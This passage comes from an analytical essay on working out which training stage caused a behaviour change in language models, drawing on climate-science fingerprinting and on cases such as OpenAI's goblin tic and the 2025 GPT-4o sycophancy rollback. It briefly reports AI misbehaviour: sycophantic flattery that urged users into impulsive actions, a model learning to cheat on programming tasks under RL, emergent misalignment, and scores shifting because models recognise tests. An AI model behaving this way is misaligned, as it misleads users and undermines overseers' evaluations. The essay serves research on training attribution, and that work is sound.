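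The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, so the audit did not explain why goblins also appeared without it. The researchers therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found nearly the same relative increase in both cases. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that made the model more playful in both conditions. The released models showed a different pattern, with the behaviour rising 40-fold under Nerdy but only 64% under the default. The training and release comparisons cover different periods and prompts, so they don't contradict each other. Still, the match seen during training evidently did not carry over to ordinary use.

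Controlled experiments show that a behaviour trained with one system prompt can spread to others, but does not always do so. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to include the word "goblin" in their answers, using a single system prompt in each training run, and then tested them with other prompts. A Llama model trained with "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers with that prompt and 51% with others. After training with a prompt for a playful mentor, the rate was 62 percentage points higher with that prompt than with others, so the habit had spread very little.

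These models learned from finished answers, whereas the Nerdy reward acted through RL. In a separate RL experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks under one prompt. It cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt, 42% with no added system prompt and 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Earlier fine-tuning on goblins without a system prompt also made sycophancy spread further when the researchers later trained sycophancy under other prompts. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the rest fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

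### From one model to the next

Developers often reuse a model's answers as SFT data, so the habit may also have spread that way. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The researchers also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop in which RL rewards a playful style, goblins become more common in the model's answers, and SFT on those answers makes them more common still.

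This makes it harder to say which stage is responsible. Removing the goblin examples from GPT-5.5's SFT data might considerably reduce how often the model mentions goblins. SFT would then have a large stage effect, even if the examples existed only because of an earlier model's RL. Finding the examples in the data does not establish that effect, because its size depends on how common they were and what the model would have done without them.

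Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the company retired Nerdy in mid-March. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence than the earlier concentration of mentions. However, it removed a prompt and left the model's weights unchanged, so it supports the view that the prompt brought out the habit but doesn't test whether the reward had created it. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality and still had a higher rate than GPT-5.4, so the prompt cannot explain that increase. Reused training data could explain it, since GPT-5.5 had begun training before the researchers found the cause.

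The company has since removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing the creature words. Even if later models stop mentioning goblins, this will not show which measure was necessary. Filtering could also reduce the habit regardless of its original cause.

### The retraining test

The most direct test of OpenAI's explanation would be to repeat the RL stage from the same checkpoint with and without the Nerdy reward, using several seeds, and count mentions of goblins under both the Nerdy and default prompts. OpenAI does not report such a test. Training both versions again with the creature words filtered from the SFT data would show how much the reuse of answers added and whether its effect depended on the reward.

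The number of runs needed depends on which effect one wants to confirm. Suppose rates vary between seeds by a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). By the earlier formula, detecting a 40-fold difference under the Nerdy prompt would take only one run of each recipe, if that spread were already known. Detecting a 1.64-fold difference under the default prompt would take about 15 runs of each. Each model would also have to produce enough responses. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts would usually find no goblins, while a million responses would contain about 100, enough to measure the model's rate to within about 20%.

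*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran this kind of test on a smaller scale. It studied how a judge's hidden preference for one animal over another can pass to a model through the judge's scores. In two settings, the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges and compared the results with paired runs that kept it. The transfer disappeared, although the models changed as much overall as in the paired runs. The removed part was only a few per cent of the reward's variance, so a small component of a reward can cause a trait.

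Even without such a test, the Nerdy reward is still the most likely main cause of the goblins in Nerdy responses, because the increase was large and the reward favoured the words directly. The case is weaker for default responses, where the increase was much smaller and the explanation depends on transfer or reused data.

### An update with several changes

An earlier incident shows how much harder attribution is when a release combines several changes. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and users found the new version excessively flattering. It also validated users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

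OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the model's sycophancy to the company's excessive focus on short-term feedback. Later that week, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

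This could describe an interaction or several small effects that nobody measured. The tests the company used to approve releases did not cover sycophancy, so a change could look beneficial while making the model slightly more sycophantic. Suppose the rate of sycophantic answers rose from 2% to 10% after three changes. The changes could interact, so that the rate stays at 2% unless all three are present, or each could multiply the rate by about 1.71 regardless of the others.

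| Comparison | All three needed | Each multiplies the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable fraction of the whole update | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rate with one change added to the old model | 2% | 3.4% |
| Attributable fraction of each change | 0.80 | 0.42 |

Withdrawing the update can provide only the values in the first row. The other rows require models trained with one change added or removed, and OpenAI reports no sycophancy measurements for such models. The fractions for the separate changes add up to 2.4 in one case and about 1.25 in the other, so they are not each change's share of responsibility.

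Before releasing the update, the company ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new model while others keep the old one. This is a good way to measure the effect of the whole update. If users are assigned at random, the two groups provide P₁ and P₀ over the same period and for similar conversations, which the later comparison of goblin mentions before and after a launch could not guarantee. But the A/B test recorded ratings, preferences and usage, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

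## Where the comparison with climate fails

An attributable fraction requires only two rates, but dividing a change among several causes by their fingerprints depends on four assumptions. The effects of the causes must be additive, the noise estimate must be about right, the simulations must respond like the real system, and the list of causes must be complete. These assumptions hold fairly well for global temperature. Each can fail badly in training, though a developer can often find out whether it has.

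### Why responses to forcings add up

Climate scientists long justified the fingerprint regression mainly by experience. Lucarini and Chekroun (2024), in *Detecting and Attributing Change in Climate and Complex Systems*, derive it from linear response theory, the part of statistical physics that predicts how a fluctuating system reacts to a small push. They treat the climate as fluctuating around a steady state, and the forcings as pushes that vary over time. To a first approximation, the average change in measure k at time t is

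change in k = Σₚ εₚ ∫ Gₖₚ(t − s) gₚ(s) ds

where gₚ(s) describes how forcing p varies over time and εₚ sets its overall size. Gₖₚ, called a Green's function, gives the response of measure k at a time t − s after a brief push. Each forcing contributes one term to the sum, and that term is its fingerprint. Whatever separates the real climate from this average is internal variability. The derivation contains no scaling factors, so with a perfect model and a complete list of forcings they should all equal 1.

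Lucarini and Chekroun checked this in a simple climate model with 37 latitudes, raising carbon dioxide for a century while aerosols peaked after about 50 years. Over 100 runs, the estimated scaling factors centred on 1. The method could attribute the change to both forcings between years 30 and 50. After that, the aerosol signal became too weak to distinguish from the noise.

The approximation gets worse when the forcings are strong or when the system is slow to recover from a disturbance. A climate eventually drifts back to its steady state after a brief forcing, but a language model has no such state, because each fine-tuning stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. Most stages are also strong forcings.

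### The same stage from a different starting point

In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes answers and a larger teacher model gives feedback on every token. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same teacher to distil into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, once directly from the base model and once after RL. They report average accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks.

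| Student | Before distillation | After distillation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.9 | 29.2 | +10.3 |
| Base model after RL | 38.5 | 28.4 | −10.1 |

A single fingerprint for distillation cannot have both signs. RL had raised accuracy by almost 20 points, but its stage effect, measured after distillation, is about −1. A regression that used the fingerprint of RL by itself would assume a large gain that does not appear in the final model.

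A milder failure appears when Acikgoz and colleagues combine two improvements to distillation. Briefly preparing the student with SFT alone raised final accuracy from 29.2% to 35.3%, and improving the teacher with RL alone raised it to 42.2%. If the gains added up, combining them would give 48.3%, but it gave 43.8%. The interaction of −4.5 points is only approximate, because the student in the combined recipe also learned from the improved teacher's answers during SFT. They report repeated seeds only for their main comparison of teachers.

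The hardest case for the regression is a stage with no visible effect. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a first round of fine-tuning left two behaviours at or near zero. Later fine-tuning on one of them raised both, but without the first round it raised only the one it targeted. The regression can't attribute any of this change to the first round, because that round's fingerprint, measured alone, is all zeros and stays zero under any scaling factor.

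The behaviour vector may therefore miss what determines how a model will respond to its next training stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* trained Llama models to give the majority answers of Democrats or Republicans to survey questions. Some learned Democratic answers from the start, and others learned Republican answers first and switched later. Both groups then leaned Democratic. After further fine-tuning on Republican answers, the switched models with three training stages gave up 83% of their Democratic answers, compared with 28% for the models that had leaned Democratic all along.

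Lucarini and Chekroun offer a partial remedy by extending the theory to the next order, which adds a fingerprint for the joint effect of each pair of forcings. The calculation is still a linear regression, but with more terms. In the earlier example of agreement with false claims, SFT would have a fingerprint of 4 points, preference optimisation 2, and their joint effect 14.

Nobody appears to have tried this for training, and it would be demanding. Models A and B differ in four ways, so the regression would have ten unknowns, one for each difference and one for each of the six pairs. It would need at least ten behaviours that respond differently. Measuring the fingerprints would take eleven recipes, close to the 16 of a full factorial experiment. This might be worth doing in a small model, but it would still miss effects that need three changes at once, and the theory was built for small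 perturbations and may not hold for large ones.

### Order

A short calculation shows where the order of training enters. Suppose training takes one step on dataset A and one on dataset B, with learning rate η. Let g be the gradient on each dataset at the starting weights θ₀, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Ignoring smaller terms, the final weights are

A then B: θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

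B then A: θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The terms in the learning rate η are the same for both training orders, so a linear theory predicts no effect of order. The difference between the two results is η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), which changes sign when the order is reversed. It shrinks with the square of the learning rate and disappears if a step on either dataset leaves the other's gradient unchanged. *Commutator Memory* (2026) studies this difference in language models and treats it as a memory of the training history in the weights.

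The effect of reordering whole stages ranges from negligible to large. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on four customer-support skills in turn. A model trained only to classify customers' intentions scored 99.5 on that skill. The final score was 98.9 when the skill was trained last of the four, but 25.9 when it was trained first. Training only small added matrices instead of all the weights preserved more of the first skill, raising its score to 78.6. In *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025), each of two stages updated its own separate set of added weights, and three different schedules gave results within 0.2 points of each other. Order evidently matters most when later stages can overwrite earlier stages' changes to the weights, as they can in an ordinary pipeline.

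*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) compared training orders for pairs of instruction datasets, using exactly the same examples in each order. For one pair, training on the more helpful dataset last gained 7.75 points over shuffling the two together. But a simpler measurement, the effect each dataset had on the target, did not in general predict the effect of order.

Sometimes a stage can matter only because it changes the effect of the next one. In the survey experiments, amplification means how much further a model leans towards one party than its training data do. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats on 85% of questions, the amplification is 15 points. When Llama went directly from SFT to GRPO, the amplification averaged 11.4 points. With a DPO stage in between, trained on an even balance of opinions, it was 0.2 points. The standard deviation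 between seeds was under 3 points for a given mixture of opinions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* suggests that DPO made the model so confident that its sampled answers to a question were mostly the same, which left GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. In the paper's direct comparison of the two orders, amplification was 0.2 points when GRPO came last and 17.3 points when DPO did. That comparison is less clean because reversing the order also changed which method trained on the unbalanced data, which always went to the last stage.

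A stage's fingerprint may change with its position in the pipeline, so developers should measure it at the position the stage will occupy, after the same earlier stages and before the same later ones.

### Sudden changes

Lucarini and Chekroun warn that fingerprinting could have large errors and biases near a tipping point. As a system approaches one, it takes longer to recover from disturbances, and its response to a forcing may become extremely large. The slower recovery is also a warning sign, because it makes the system's fluctuations resemble their own recent past for longer.

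Fine-tuning can also produce sudden changes, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it always does. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a 360-million-parameter model after every training step. For one sentence, the gap between competing scores grew by only about 0.01 a step. The output barely moved for nine steps, then its probability rose from 0.5 to 0.95 in a single step. For another sentence, the change was smooth. Across ten sentences and five learning rates, the learning rate multiplied by one property of the sentence distinguished all the sudden changes from all the gradual ones.

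The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), three models refused only about 2 to 3% of harmful prompts throughout fine-tuning, with no clear transition. A fourth, which had already been instruction-tuned, reached a refusal rate between 8% and 40%, depending on the training objective.

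Behaviours may also change at different times. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on flawed medical data and tested every checkpoint. They report in *Emergent Misalignment* that invented facts became common early in training, and that other misbehaviour appeared after a distinct lag.

This is a more serious problem for the regression than a jump in a single score. Suppose a full stage raises invented facts by 20 points and malicious answers by 10, but half the stage raises them by 18 and 0. A scaling factor multiplies every effect in a fingerprint by the same amount, and no multiple of (20, 10) gives (18, 0). If the developer of model B measured the effect of a long RL stage and used it to explain a modest extension, the regression might attribute the mismatch to some other change.

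The developer can check whether the behaviours rise in proportion to the new data by training on a quarter, half and all of it. If runs with different seeds fall into two separate groups, that also suggests the recipe is near a threshold, where small differences decide which side a run ends up on. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, by Arnold and Lörch, presents a method for locating such transitions during fine-tuning. The method combines a statistical measure of change in the model's outputs with properties described in plain English, which a language model scores. When a transition lies between two checkpoints, comparing them directly is safer than fitting a fingerprint.

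### Noise that depends on the recipe

A climate control run provides one estimate of internal variability for the whole analysis, but the repeated fine-tuning runs described earlier showed that seed noise varies with the behaviour, the model and the stage. The survey experiments showed that it can also vary greatly between recipes for the same model and test. For OLMo 2, the standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds was 1.2 points after SFT and DPO, but 7.6 after SFT, GRPO and DPO.

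Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points under the old recipe and 7.6 points under the new one, and a developer compares one run of each. A developer who measured the noise only in the old recipe, and assumed it was the same in the new one, would calculate a standard error of √(1.2² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.7 points for the difference. A six-point change would then look like 3.5 standard errors. The correct standard error is √(1.2² + 7.6²) ≈ 7.7 points, so the same change is less than one standard error. Repeating both recipes avoids this mistake.

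Test scores can vary between runs even when the validation loss is stable. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026), a small study of models trained on cybersecurity reports, found that two runs of the same recipe differed by up to 10.8 points on a test, while the validation loss was stable to about 0.00005.

Dethier (2025) argues in *Stability, Robustness Reasoning, and Measuring the Human Contribution to Warming* that errors in estimating internal variability matter less for climate than critics feared. Three recent studies used internal variability in different ways, yet put human-caused warming in 2010–2019 at 1.11, 1.06 and 1.03°C, compared with 1.06°C observed. The studies can agree because doubling the variability barely changes the main conclusion, as the stress tests by Sippel and colleagues show. Dethier reads those tests generously, putting the human share of warming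 at 70% or more in the most extreme case, whereas the shares given earlier fell to 56% for the most variable climate model. With either figure, the estimate of variability would have to be very wrong before the detection failed.

The argument depends on the size of the signal, so it carries over only to large behavioural changes. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the 38-point shift that Bhatia and colleagues saw during SFT would remain significant even if the true noise were three times as large. But the six-point gap between models A and B is significant only if the standard deviation is no more than about 1.8 points.

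Dethier also explains that agreement between studies supports a hypothesis only if we would expect disagreement were the hypothesis false. The three climate studies would have agreed even with poor estimates of internal variability, so their agreement doesn't confirm those estimates. Similarly, if Newton's laws were wrong, repeated measurements of the sun's mass from the motion of Mars would still agree, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if measurements from several planets did.

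SFT runs with different seeds that start from the same midtraining checkpoint would agree with one another even if that checkpoint were unusual, so their agreement is weak evidence about the effects of the midtraining data.

### Small models in place of large ones

A climate model is imperfect, but it represents the same physical processes as the real climate, such as the absorption of radiation and the circulation of air and water. Small language models share much of their design and data with large ones, but no law comparable to those of physics guarantees that a dataset will change both in the same way, so a developer who measures fingerprints in a small model has to assume that the large model would change similarly.

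The evidence for this assumption is fairly good for ordinary changes to training data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the choice of training data generally affected predictions very similarly in large models and in models up to 175 times smaller. The small models predicted poorly only when they were about 370 times smaller. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes developers accurately predicting the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It also cites work in which small models stopped being a valid guide to choosing data once other training settings changed.

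Abilities that appear only at large scale are the clearest exception. Heineman and colleagues note that on some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until their training compute is large. A small model's fingerprint for such an ability would be zero whatever the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly concludes that small models may give little warning of hazardous abilities.

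The value fingerprints that Liu and colleagues measured agreed closely among models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, but that is less than a fivefold range. Interactions may also differ between models of similar size from different families. The balanced DPO stage that nearly eliminated amplification in Llama raised it from 1.9 to 6.1 points in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. That rise is within the seed noise, but amplification certainly did not fall as it did in Llama. Lucarini and Chekroun warn of a similar problem with combining fingerprints from different climate models, since each has its own patterns of natural variability. They recommend many runs of one model instead.

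It is hard to tell from the scaling factor alone whether small models are a poor stand-in for a large one. In climate, a factor of 0.6 suggests that the simulations exaggerate the response. In training, it could also mean that larger models respond less to the same data, or that a later stage undid part of the effect. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* points out that small experiments can't establish that their own results predict those of large models, so this has to be checked at a larger scale. The developer of model B could measure the fingerprint of the longer RL stage at three small sizes, extrapolate to full size, and compare the prediction with the measured effect of one change that is feasible at that size, such as running RL at the old length.

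### Causes that pass from model to model

Climate scientists measure greenhouse gases and sunlight separately from temperature. Developers have complete records of their training data, but the name of a stage may be a poor guide to what those data contain. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting existing models, describes a pipeline in which the developers mixed instruction-style examples into continued pretraining and ran no separate SFT stage before preference optimisation. It makes little sense to ask what effect SFT had on that model, though one could still ask about the effect of those examples.

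Training data can also carry a trait that no one would find by reading the data. In the survey experiments, Llama models with opposite political, religious or educational leanings answered 5,000 ordinary test questions, such as school mathematics problems. Smaller models then trained on these teachers' answers. In every grouping of the results, the smaller models' leanings moved towards their teachers', by an average of 1.5 to 5.6 points on the questions the teachers' training had covered. The transfer was weak compared with the 63-point gap between the teachers, but it occurred even though the smaller models' training data contained no opinion questions.

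The goblin feedback loop was a more visible case of one model generation's habits entering the next one's training data. Such feedback complicates the usual advice to hold other things fixed. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (Risser, Ombadi and Wehner, 2024) distinguishes a confounder, which influences both the suspected cause and the outcome, from a mediator, which lies on the path between them. One should adjust for a confounder, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect. If an earlier model's RL reward led it to mention goblins, and its answers became training data, those answers are a mediator. Filtering them from both versions of a retraining experiment would understate the reward's effect.

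To trace such causes, developers need to record which model wrote each training example and what that model was trained on. They can then keep the prompts, have a different model write the answers, and retrain. If the behaviour changes, the source of the answers is the likely cause, even if both sets of answers looked harmless.

When a developer knows about another cause but not its strength, they can use a precaution from climate research, which is to penalise errors that correlate with that cause. In *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022) trained a regression to estimate carbon dioxide forcing from temperature maps. When the sun's output varied far more than it had in the training simulations, the typical error rose from 0.33 to 1.32 watts per square metre. Penalising errors that correlated with the sun's output raised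 the error under normal conditions to 0.42 but lowered it under the strong variations to 0.62.

A developer could similarly train small models on varying amounts of machine-written data, then choose a combination of behaviours that responds to the new preference pairs but hardly changes with the amount of machine-written data. This method is untested for language models, and it would protect only against causes the developer had thought to vary. It also wouldn't correct scores that changed because the model recognised the tests.

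### Where developers are better placed

Climate scientists can remove a forcing only in a climate model, so the result depends on how realistic the model is. They can instead work from observations alone, as Risser and colleagues explain, which is quick and takes few resources but risks confusing the cause with something that changed alongside it. AI developers can retrain the real system, so they can measure the interactions, order effects and unequal noise that can mislead a regression.

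Developers can also examine a model's internal activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned models on several datasets in sequence, then trained a simple classifier on their activations. For a Llama model, the classifier distinguished material from the first and sixth stages about 85% of the time. When the researchers mixed all the data from the start, it did no better than guessing. The activations therefore contained information about when the models had learned something, which has no obvious counterpart in a temperature record.

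That information can narrow the search for a cause, but it doesn't establish one. A model may have learned a fact in the first stage and begun to misuse it only after the sixth. Internal change can also be a poor guide to behaviour, since *Tracking Representation Dynamics* found substantial reorganisation inside the three models whose refusal rates hardly changed. Again, testing whether an internal difference affects behaviour requires intervening on the model or its training.

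These advantages change what developers should borrow from climate science. Several practices transfer well: distinguishing detection from attribution, measuring noise before naming causes, checking what a fit leaves unexplained, and comparing rates with and without a cause. The fingerprint regression transfers less well. It suits small, late changes to a recipe that have clearly different effects, and it can help a developer decide which retraining experiment to run first. But it is too error-prone to replace the experiment for whole stages, especially early ones.

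Outsiders lack most of these advantages. Someone who has only two finished models, with no intermediate checkpoints or training data, can't repeat the training to measure how much the results vary by chance, or to see what happens when a stage is left out. They are in a weaker position than a climate scientist, who at least has a long record of observations and independently measured forcings. They can show that the two models behave differently, but can rarely tell which stage was responsible.
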